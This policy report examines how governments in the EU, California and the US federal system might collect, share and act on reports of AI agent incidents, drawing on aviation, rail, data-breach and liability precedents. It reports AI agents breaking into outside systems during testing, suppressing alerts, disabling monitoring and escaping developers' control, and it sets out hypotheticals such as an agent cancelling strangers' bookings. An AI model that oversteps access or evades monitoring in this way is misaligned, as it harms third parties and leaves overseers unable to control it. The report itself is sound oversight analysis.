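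The EU's AI Office has by far the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test models itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But an incident report does not automatically lead to an inquiry. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

National authorities in the EU will receive reports about high-risk systems once the postponed rules apply. They will have seven days to take appropriate measures and will have to immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident. The table leaves out New York and Illinois, whose laws are not yet in force. A dash means the detail is not in any of the cited sources.

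| Recipient | Can demand more information | Can punish or order changes | Who else may learn of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | No, but the Attorney General can sue | Other US authorities; governor and legislature through a yearly summary |
| EU AI Office | Yes, and can test the model | Yes | National authorities; some foreign regulators |
| EU national authorities | Yes | Yes | The Commission, immediately |
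| NIST, NSA and CISA | Not under their guidance | Not under their guidance | – |
| Super Intelligence Force | No legal power so far | No legal power so far | – |

### The Super Intelligence Force and the Accord

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who has to design the process for reporting incidents.

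The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability".

Michael's system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. A company that ignored the demand would therefore not break any law, though it might be reluctant to antagonize the chairman of the Federal Trade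 Commission and a senior official of a department that buys AI.

Progress since then has been slow. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described work on national standards for reporting safety incidents, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, mentions only possible approaches. The task force has one subcommittee for incident reporting and another for law enforcement. Companies will want to know whether the first can pass their reports to the second.

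The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a separate arrangement, signed on 29 September by six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called it "morally binding".

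The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

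The controls are meant to address the kind of failure seen in 2026. They should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to show the auditors' findings to the government or the public. Michael's reporting process has no date either.

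The auditor's main audience may therefore be the company's own board. This has some value, because a board can dismiss a chief executive. But the board also has a duty to the company and may have little reason to tell a hotel or a foreign government about a break-in.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries and identified seven dimensions on which systems differ. The table uses these dimensions to compare a long-running US aviation system, California's law and the voluntary federal channel of October 2026.

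| Dimension | Aviation Safety Reporting System | California's SB 53 | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation staff to NASA | Developers and the public to an emergency office | Developers to three agencies |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security | Safety, sometimes also security |
| How far the risk has gone | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm | Incidents and near misses |
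| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential | – |
| Action afterwards | Warnings and a public database | Yearly summary; possible lawsuit for not reporting | – |

The labels for California are debatable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy, which is closer to learning. But a law that collects reports mainly after someone has been hurt will not produce much evidence.

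The most important choice in designing a reporting system is whether the institution that receives the reports can punish the company, because this affects the other choices. If it can, few companies will volunteer embarrassing information, so the law has to require reporting. That duty is enforceable only if the law makes clear which events count, which usually leads to a high threshold, such as a death. An institution that can't punish anyone can ask for reports of less serious and less clearly defined events, but it has to persuade people to send them.

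Some evidence suggests that reporting to an authority with legal powers changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of US states that required companies to report data breaches to the Attorney General. Consumers' complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

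Companies also have a reason to be evasive with a regulator. When US car safety rules were unclear about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers gave confusing answers or denied that a problem affected safety. One later recalled cars for a problem it had said did not affect safety. Regulators may not want reports either, because a long list of failures can make it look as if they have done their job badly.

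A candid report about an AI agent is especially risky for its author. Hoefer notes that it may show which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time, which would help other developers but also a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both to learn from failures and to hold providers accountable may need a separate system for each.

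### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the work to NASA, which does aviation research but doesn't regulate airlines.

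The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report with their name and contact details. NASA's analysts can call to ask questions. They then remove anything that could identify the person and send back the part of the form with the name, which serves as proof that the person reported. The rest goes into a database that anyone can search. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. With some exceptions, such as accidents and crimes, the FAA can't use the report to punish the person who sent it.

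By 2023 the system had received over two million reports, or more than 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim credit its success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the aviation industry early in the design. The reports have also revealed hazards that no other source had picked up.

The US rail regulator copied the idea, and NASA runs that version too. But only 23 of about 800 railroads (3%) had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. That is the share of companies, so the share of rail staff with access could be much higher or lower.

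NASA's involvement was not enough to make the rail reporting system succeed. One important difference from aviation is that a pilot can report to NASA without the airline's agreement, while a rail worker can do so only if the employer has joined the system. A rail company that worries about its reputation can therefore prevent all its staff from using the system by not joining.

### Airline or railroad

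Like the rail system, the federal channel for AI incidents depends on companies choosing to report. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as well as airlines. AI companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their staff have almost no trade unions, whereas unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes. AI failures also affect many industries, so there is no single group of experts like the one that reads pilots' reports.

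The aviation model is also hard to copy because a promise not to punish is valuable only to someone who expects punishment. A pilot who reports a mistake may keep a licence that the FAA could otherwise suspend. An AI researcher has no licence to lose, and most of the known break-ins of 2026 probably broke no reporting law, so a government agency's promise would protect an AI company from very little. The company would worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity. A voluntary channel might therefore work better if companies also faced a stricter mandatory one.

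The other difference is that NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, while only a few companies train the most powerful models. If there were six leading developers and a database described an attack by one developer's agents, a reader would start with a one-in-six chance of guessing which developer it was. The kind of test that went wrong might be enough to identify the company. To keep the company anonymous, the database would have to leave out so much detail that other companies might learn little from it.

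The argument is different for people who use agents at work. Many thousands of hotels, travel agencies and hospitals may deploy agents, so a clerk in Lisbon who reports a strange cancellation could stay anonymous fairly easily. Aviation therefore seems a good model for reports from these people, but rail is the better comparison for the large providers, and it suggests that a purely voluntary system would miss many failures.

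The United States could set up two reporting channels. Providers would have to tell a regulator whenever an agent entered someone else's system without permission. A body without powers to punish, perhaps NIST, would collect reports of flaws and near misses from companies and individual employees. The attack on Hugging Face would have gone to the regulator, and OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service would have gone to the second body. NASA makes a similar distinction with its exceptions for accidents and crimes. Without a clear boundary between the channels, a company could send its worst failures to the body that can't punish it and claim to have reported them.

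The NSA would be an awkward choice for the second body, because some companies and most foreign victims will hesitate to describe an unfixed weakness to an intelligence agency.

### One office, one desk or one format

Having two channels doesn't tell a hotel clerk which one to use. Governments can organise the reception of reports in at least three ways.

The simplest arrangement is a single central office that receives and analyses every report. MedWatch, the US system for problems with medicines and medical devices, comes close to this, with different forms for different groups of people. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the regulator's central database are ones the law requires manufacturers to submit. A central AI office could notice that four companies had the same fault in the same month. But if it was badly run or short of staff, no other office would have the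 reports.

A government can also have one desk that takes in reports and sends them to the responsible agencies, so the person reporting doesn't have to know which agency handles what. The US National Response Center, which the Coast Guard runs, passes reports of environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of train accidents to the rail regulator. For AI agents, such a desk could send a report of leaked patient records to the health and privacy authorities, and a report of a falsified activity log to an AI regulator. If a hospital's agent had done both, all of these authorities would get the same report.

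An AI failure is harder to recognise than an oil spill. A guest who arrives at a hotel and finds no room may not know that an agent was involved, and the reporting desk could easily send the complaint to a consumer office, which would file it with thousands of others. The desk's staff would need a short list of questions to ask, such as whether the other party used automated software.

The third arrangement leaves existing offices in place but gives them a common reporting format. Dixon and Frase (2024) call this a federated framework in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a CSET paper. One authority would set the minimum contents of every report, and agencies and private organisations could add their own questions, for example about patients or aircraft. Dixon and Frase warn that relying on individual states would probably produce uneven data. They found this problem in the AI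 Incident Database and AIAAIC, two public collections that are hard to compare because they classify harm differently.

A common format would save a lot of work. If the nine recipients of reports in the United States and Europe each had their own form, there would be 36 pairs of forms to reconcile (9 × 8 / 2). With a common format, each office would only have to match its own form to the standard, for nine matches in total. California and New York already ask for the same four items, but a format based on those four would omit even the version of the model involved.

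A reporting desk and a common format would work well together. The desk would make reporting easier and the format would let offices compare reports, while each office kept its own powers. A single central office would spot patterns better, but it would take much longer to create, and Congress would have to agree on who runs it.

Wei and Heim describe other industries that manage with several reporting systems. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation staff, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has three for different kinds of nuclear site. Having several systems is not a problem, provided that someone compares the reports they receive.

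### One break-in and three governments

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a California provider searches its logs and finds that an agent in testing had guessed a password at the Lisbon hotel. The agent read some bookings, found a login for an Australian government tourism database and used it. Neither the hotel nor the Australian agency has noticed.

The three US states would probably receive no report, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if the provider filed one in California, SB 53 lists only American recipients to whom the state can forward it. The state could send the report to the federal government, which might then inform Australia.

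The AI Office might receive a report by 6 March, if the provider followed the five-day deadline in the Code of Practice and accepted that the Code covered models in testing. The Office could pass the report to the Portuguese authorities. The hotel might also have to notify Portugal's data protection authority, but only after it learned of the break-in.

Passing the report on to Australia would be harder. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities that apply the law to protect confidential information, including trade secrets. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and EU countries share such information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate protection. The Australian tourism agency is not a regulator, so even with an arrangement, the information might have to go first to a different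 Australian office, which would need permission to pass it on.

These limits need not prevent a simple warning. The name of the affected database and the time of the intrusion are unlikely to be the provider's trade secrets. The AI Office could tell the Australian agency to change its passwords while keeping the provider's description of its model and testing methods confidential. It would help if the AI Act said clearly that such warnings are allowed, because a cautious official who is unsure what counts as confidential may send nothing.

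The voluntary US channel could be faster. The NSA and its Australian counterpart have worked closely for decades, so a warning could reach Australia within hours. But intelligence agencies may classify what they receive, and the people who run a tourism database often can't read classified documents, so the warning would have to come in a form they could use.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which countries can adapt to their own laws. The three countries in the example, the United States, Portugal and Australia, are all OECD members and could adopt it without negotiating a new one. Australian officials could then compare the provider's report with earlier ones from other countries. But adopting the framework wouldn't give anyone permission to share a report, and it wouldn't help if the provider never filed one. Countries would also have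 to agree to collect reports of near misses, which the OECD does not count as incidents.

Australia would also have trouble getting answers to follow-up questions. After the Medicare breach, it could ask OpenAI for details because OpenAI had offered a briefing. A government that doubted a US company's account would have to seek help from American or European authorities, and California's office could not compel an answer either. The AI Office could compel one, but it enforces EU law and might not prioritize a question about an Australian database.

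A direct call from the provider on 1 March would serve the victims better than any of these routes. The offices are more useful for checking that the provider made the call. A report form could require the name of each affected organisation, when the provider told it and who confirmed receipt. If the Australian entry was blank, the AI Office would know it had to act.

### Who reads the reports

An office that receives such a form needs staff who can tell whether the answers make sense, for example by noticing that an important log is missing from a provider's explanation. Hiring these people is harder than handling the number of reports, which may be manageable. If ten providers each sent 32 individual reports and four summaries a year, as under the rule with quarterly summaries described earlier, the office would receive 360 documents, and two people could handle them at one working day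 per document.

Most people with this knowledge work in a small field and move between jobs within it. According to the contributors' notes to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* says that California's early choices, including how it sorts incident information, will affect its handling of AI risks for years. The writer who joined the Office of Emergency Services should help it with those choices. The moves to Anthropic and OpenAI are not improper, but officials who may later want a job at an AI company could be reluctant to ask it difficult questions.

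This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Companies can also capture an agency by being its main source of information. The FAA's voluntary programmes depend on a close relationship with airlines, and Wei and Heim warn that a similar relationship with AI companies could raise concerns about capture. A receiving office could reduce the risk by also taking reports from victims, employees and researchers and comparing them with the companies' accounts.

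The risk is greater when companies write the rules. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such bodies can be strong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises one that can fine stockbrokers and expel them from the industry. But that organisation has thousands of member firms. A body with six members, most of which had similar failures in the same year, might find it hard to discipline any of them, and no federal agency currently has a clear mandate to supervise it.

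Confidentiality may be necessary to get honest answers, but it also makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders can't see whether an office followed up on the reports it received. Each office could publish how many reports it received, how many led to questions, how many it forwarded and how long this took, without naming any company. If an office received 40 reports in a year and asked no questions, legislators would know that something was wrong.

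Publishing these numbers would also discourage offices from keeping reports to themselves. SB 53 allows California's office to forward reports but doesn't require it to, so an official who worries about leaking trade secrets can wait. EU law is better in this respect because national authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. But the Commission doesn't have to warn other companies that use the same agent.

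Congress may also make sharing harder by letting the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse. The act protects companies from some lawsuits when they exchange information about cyber threats, and it was due to expire on 11 December, according to EconoTimes. Even if Congress extends it, the act may not cover information about an agent that causes trouble without hacking anything, such as one that submits visa applications.

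Some delays, such as the slow handling of OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, have nothing to do with law. Any office that receives reports about AI agents needs someone on duty at weekends and an up-to-date list of people to call. It should also tell the sender where the report has gone, so that a provider or a hotel clerk can try someone else if the office has not passed it on.

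## Penalties, legal protection and repair after a report

Other companies can learn from a candid report about an agent's failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can use it against the company that wrote it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the first major example of this conflict involving AI agents.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. A state official had earlier said that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold, which would mean that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

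Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites the company's publications. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both publications are useful warnings to other AI companies, but Bonta uses them to argue that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

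Company lawyers could see the gap between 80 and 27 as a reason to publish more, or the use of OpenAI's research as a reason to publish less. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. OpenAI says it has been transparent with Bonta's office. If the complaint is right, the company was much more open with METR's investigators than with Bonta's office, which could punish it.

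The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, for example one for every customer the company misled. The court orders Bonta wants could matter more, because they would force OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

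### Liability when an agent harms a stranger

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, allows both criminal charges and civil claims, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains. It requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. A person who guesses a hotel's password and reads its bookings clearly meets this requirement. If an AI agent does the same during a test, a prosecutor has to find a person who intended it.

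In August 2026, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the act in such a case. No court has decided how to establish intent when an AI system breaks in by itself, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Also that August, an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the act against Perplexity, whose agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. But those agents were working for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on an agent that nobody sent.

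Criminal cases look especially difficult. Some legal experts told Tucker (2026) in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden without evidence that a company designed its models to hack other networks. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had brought no charges by 13 October, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawmakers and lawyers are also debating whether to rely on the Federal Trade Commission or on new legislation.

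Intent would be easier to prove if staff knew that an agent was inside somebody else's system and let it continue. The best evidence against the company might be a record of an engineer opening an alert about this. A law that punished companies only for what their staff knew would give them a reason to monitor their agents less.

To prove negligence, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm, but not that the company intended it. Strict liability applies even to a careful company. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks US courts are unlikely to impose it if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to find fault with a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry has few settled standards of care.

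One security executive told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible if they leave its cage unlocked. US courts generally go further and hold owners of wild animals strictly liable, so the owner would have to pay even if the tiger broke a good lock. Calo expects courts to be less strict with AI companies.

A negligence case depends heavily on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July support that argument. Reports can also make later failures easier to foresee. Hoefer expects a record of incidents to help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. A company whose agents escape next year in the way OpenAI's did would find it hard to argue that it had no warning. A candid report can therefore create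 legal risk both for its author and for competitors that ignore it.

Some victims in the EU will be able to claim compensation more easily under the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

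If an agent deletes a customer's family photographs instead of sorting them, the customer can bring a claim under the directive, which covers the destruction of private data. If the customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as the activity log, with protection for trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court can also presume that the agent was defective, or that the defect caused the loss, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely. The provider can try to rebut these presumptions.

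The directive would have done little for the victims of 2026, even if it had applied earlier. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Hugging Face and Services Australia. A company is not liable for a product it has never released or supplied to anyone, which probably excludes research prototypes. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the guest in Lisbon couldn't use it to recover the price of another room.

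The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped the guest by making it easier to prove that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful action. In early 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The guest therefore has to rely on Portuguese law, and few people would sue over one night in a hotel.

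### Four ways to protect a candid report

Suppose the testers of the Lisbon agent warned their managers in January that it cancelled strangers' bookings, and the managers carelessly released it anyway. In March it cancels 200 bookings, which costs the guests €300 each, or €60,000 in total. The provider's response is exemplary. It notices the failure within a day, telephones the hotels and sends the regulator a full report that mentions the January warning.

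| Approach | The provider | The guests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Pays nothing | Bear the €60,000 loss | Carelessness costs nothing if the company reports it |
| Protecting the report only | Can still face a fine and lawsuits | Can sue, but need other evidence | The company may keep fewer records |
| Lighter penalties | Pays a smaller fine | Can sue as usual | Lawsuits may still deter reporting |
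| Separate systems | Can face a fine for the cancellations, but not for sharing lessons | Can sue as usual | The boundary may be unclear |

Full immunity would produce the most candid reports, but it would be unfair to the guests. Managers could also release another risky agent, knowing that a prompt report would remove the company's liability. And one country's immunity would not bind others. If US law had protected OpenAI after it reported the Medicare breach, Australia could still have taken action under its own law.

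In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed a safe harbour against liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This could protect a company from liability for sending a report, or for anything it discloses in the report. Legislators would have to specify which, because the second reading comes close to full immunity.

Protecting only the report seems fairer. The guests' lawyers couldn't use the provider's report to the regulator, but they could still demand the activity log and the testers' January emails. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 likewise keeps reports, and material that companies create solely to prepare them, out of lawsuits, but doesn't protect companies' other records.

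This protection could still change what companies write down. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear litigation may deliberately document less. If the protection covered only the report, the provider in the example might tell its testers to give their next warning by phone rather than in writing. The protection should therefore come with data preservation rules, such as those GovAI recommends, that require providers to keep test results and logs.

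A lighter penalty gives a company a reason to report. When setting a fine under EU data protection law, authorities consider whether the company itself reported the violation. But the reduction must be large enough to make reporting less expensive than hiding the failure. Suppose a provider faces a €1 million fine for carelessness and another €1 million for hiding the failure, and a hidden failure has a 20% chance of being discovered. If the provider reports, it pays €1 million. If it doesn't, it pays €2 million one time in five, or €400,000 on average, so it has a financial reason to hide the failure.

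If the regulator cuts the fine for a prompt report by 60%, to €400,000, reporting costs the company the same as staying silent, and a slightly larger cut makes reporting cheaper. The regulator then gets the report, and the penalty deters carelessness almost as well as before, because without the discount the company would have stayed silent and paid €400,000 on average. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument in 1994.

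If a hidden failure had a 50% chance of coming to light, hiding it would cost €1 million on average, the same as reporting it without any discount. Protection for whistleblowers and better records from victims' systems make discovery more likely, so they reduce the need for leniency. The example leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, which could make a company stay silent even with a large discount.

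If learning and enforcement had separate systems, the 200 cancellations would clearly go to the regulator. The January warning is harder to place, because if the provider had sent it to the learning body at the time, the regulator would want it in March as proof of carelessness. The learning body should refuse to hand over the report, since providers would otherwise stop sending them. The regulator should still be able to get the original test results from the provider.

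These approaches can be combined. A good arrangement for the careless provider would reduce its fine because it reported promptly, and would keep the report out of court. The guests could still bring claims and use the underlying records as evidence. A company that falsified a log or repeated the same failure should get no reduction. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which makes sense because nobody yet knows how large a reduction would persuade AI companies to report.

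### Evidence from data breaches, hospitals and carmakers

The best evidence that reporting duties change conduct comes from US data breach laws, since states adopted different rules at different times. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) compared each state that adopted a rule with a weighted average of states that had not. He chose the weights so that the average matched the state's earlier rate of identity theft reports, then used the difference in rates after the rule took effect to estimate its effect. The reports come from a Federal Trade Commission database covering about 20 years.

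| Rule | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| They must also notify the attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.58% |
| They must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| They must notify people within a fixed time | −9.32% |
| They must report stolen encrypted data if the thief also has the key | −11.46% |
| Victims can sue | −3.40% |
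| Companies can't skip the notice by judging a breach low-risk | +4.91% |

Wei and Heim take their figures of 10.1% for notifying attorneys general and 13.1% for closing the encryption loophole from this study. They differ slightly from the published figures, which both refer to reports of identity theft. Notifying a regulator was associated with about 11 fewer reports per 100,000 people, from a level of roughly 111.

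The study has important limits. It counts reports of identity theft, which many victims never file. Only some states' agencies contribute directly to the database. A national company may also follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which would make the rule look less effective than it is. In some cases the comparison states did not match well even before the rule changed.

Other researchers disagree with parts of Kesari's findings. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of data over the longer term. They suggest that inconsistent standards and poor public information may be to blame. Richard Sullivan and Jesse Maniff agree with Kesari that notifying regulators reduces identity theft, but they find that encryption rules and time limits increase it. The result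 about regulators is therefore more convincing than the one about encryption, though neither is settled.

Kesari thinks the laws work mainly by helping people protect themselves after a breach, for example by freezing their credit, and much less by damaging companies' reputations. If the same is true of AI agents, a prompt warning to the hotel will prevent more harm than a press release that embarrasses the provider. Letting victims sue had only a small effect, which also suggests that limited legal protection for reports would not reduce safety much. But US courts often dismiss lawsuits over data breaches because the harm is hard to value, so lawsuits might have a stronger effect where damages are clearer.

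Evidence that legal protection encourages reporting is weaker. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Physicians may not act as they say they would, and a physician has more to fear personally than an AI company does.

Companies can also exploit vague rules, as some carmakers did with the US rules on safety defects. A discount for "early" and "candid" reports would invite similar evasion. The law could set a deadline in hours from the first alert, list the facts a report must contain, and cancel the discount if the company leaves out something it knew.

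### From the report to the repair

Even a prompt, candid and well-protected report may not make the agent safer. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix each failure, and having someone check that they carry out the plan. After the 200 cancellations, such a plan would have to involve several organisations.

| Problem | Repair | Responsible | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent treats other people's bookings as obstacles | Retrain it | AI company | Repeated bookings at a full practice hotel |
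| The software lets it cancel any booking | Allow it to cancel only bookings it has made | Software supplier | Attempts to cancel other bookings |
| The hotels' accounts have too many permissions | Remove them | Hotels | The same attempts, through each hotel's account |
| Managers ignored the January warning | Let the test team stop a release | AI company | A review of how managers handled later warnings |

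A plan that covered only the retraining would miss the other three problems. The regulator may have no power over the hotels, but it could require the AI company to tell them what to change and ask them to confirm that they have done so.

Checking that a retrained agent has improved can take many tests. Suppose an agent used to cancel a stranger's booking in one of every 50 attempts, and the company says it has reduced this to one in 500. An agent that had not improved at all would still get through 100 attempts without a failure about 13% of the time (0.98^100). An inspector needs about 1,500 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 500. The tests should also vary, because an agent trained on one practice hotel may behave differently at another.

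According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must describe the chain of events, the root cause and their corrective actions after a serious incident. They must send updates every four weeks after the initial report until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also keep the documents for at least five years. These requirements are much better than California's four-item form, but the AI Office should check for itself whether an incident is resolved, because a company under pressure to resume work may declare it resolved too early.

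The October 2026 federal guidance also asks companies to strengthen their controls before restarting their systems, as Hoefer notes. Anthropic set itself a similar condition after the false murder tip, but OpenAI resumed its cyber tests within days of the 5 July alert.

Completely shutting down an agent that customers already use can itself cause harm, for example to travellers in the middle of a trip. The Lisbon provider could let the agent keep searching and booking, but require a person to approve every cancellation until the tests are complete. Someone who is not responsible for the product's sales or deadlines should decide when to lift the restriction.

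Other providers also need to know what went wrong. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. After the first intrusion during Irregular's tests, a regulator could have sent every large AI company a short notice asking whether its test targets shared names with real companies. The notice wouldn't have needed to name Google or reveal anything about Gemini. If the regulator had also asked each company to report what it had checked, a later failure of the same kind would be much harder to excuse.

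### Auditors and insurers

A regulator may lack the staff to check every repair. Under a blueprint for federal AI rules from ARI, an advocacy group, independent auditors would check whether developers meet minimum safety standards. An auditor could also test whether the repairs from a company's last ten corrective plans still work. This would be especially useful for AI agents, because a new model can bring back a failure that the company had fixed in the old one.

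If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving the auditors, receiving their findings directly and occasionally repeating their tests. The IAPS proposal creates another incentive by having developers pay a deposit, which they get back in stages if they take part in the reporting arrangement in good faith. But a deposit small enough for a start-up to afford would be too small to influence OpenAI, so the amount would have to depend on the company's revenue.

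Insurers could give customers a financial reason to be careful. Hoefer expects incident records to show insurers which controls reduce risk. An insurer might charge the travel agency less if a person approves every cancellation, or refuse to pay claims if the agency has switched off its logs. The insurer could also require customers to report near misses, and warn all of them when it sees the same fault twice.

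But an insurer that will have to pay the guests may advise its customer to admit as little as possible. The law could stop insurers from refusing a claim on the grounds that the company warned its victims or reported to a regulator.

Insurance will probably work better for companies that use agents than for those that build them. An insurer covering thousands of hotels and travel agencies can collect enough claims to compare their controls. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a fault in one of those models could cause losses for all its customers at once. Insurers would find that risk hard to price, and the largest AI companies may choose to pay for their own losses.
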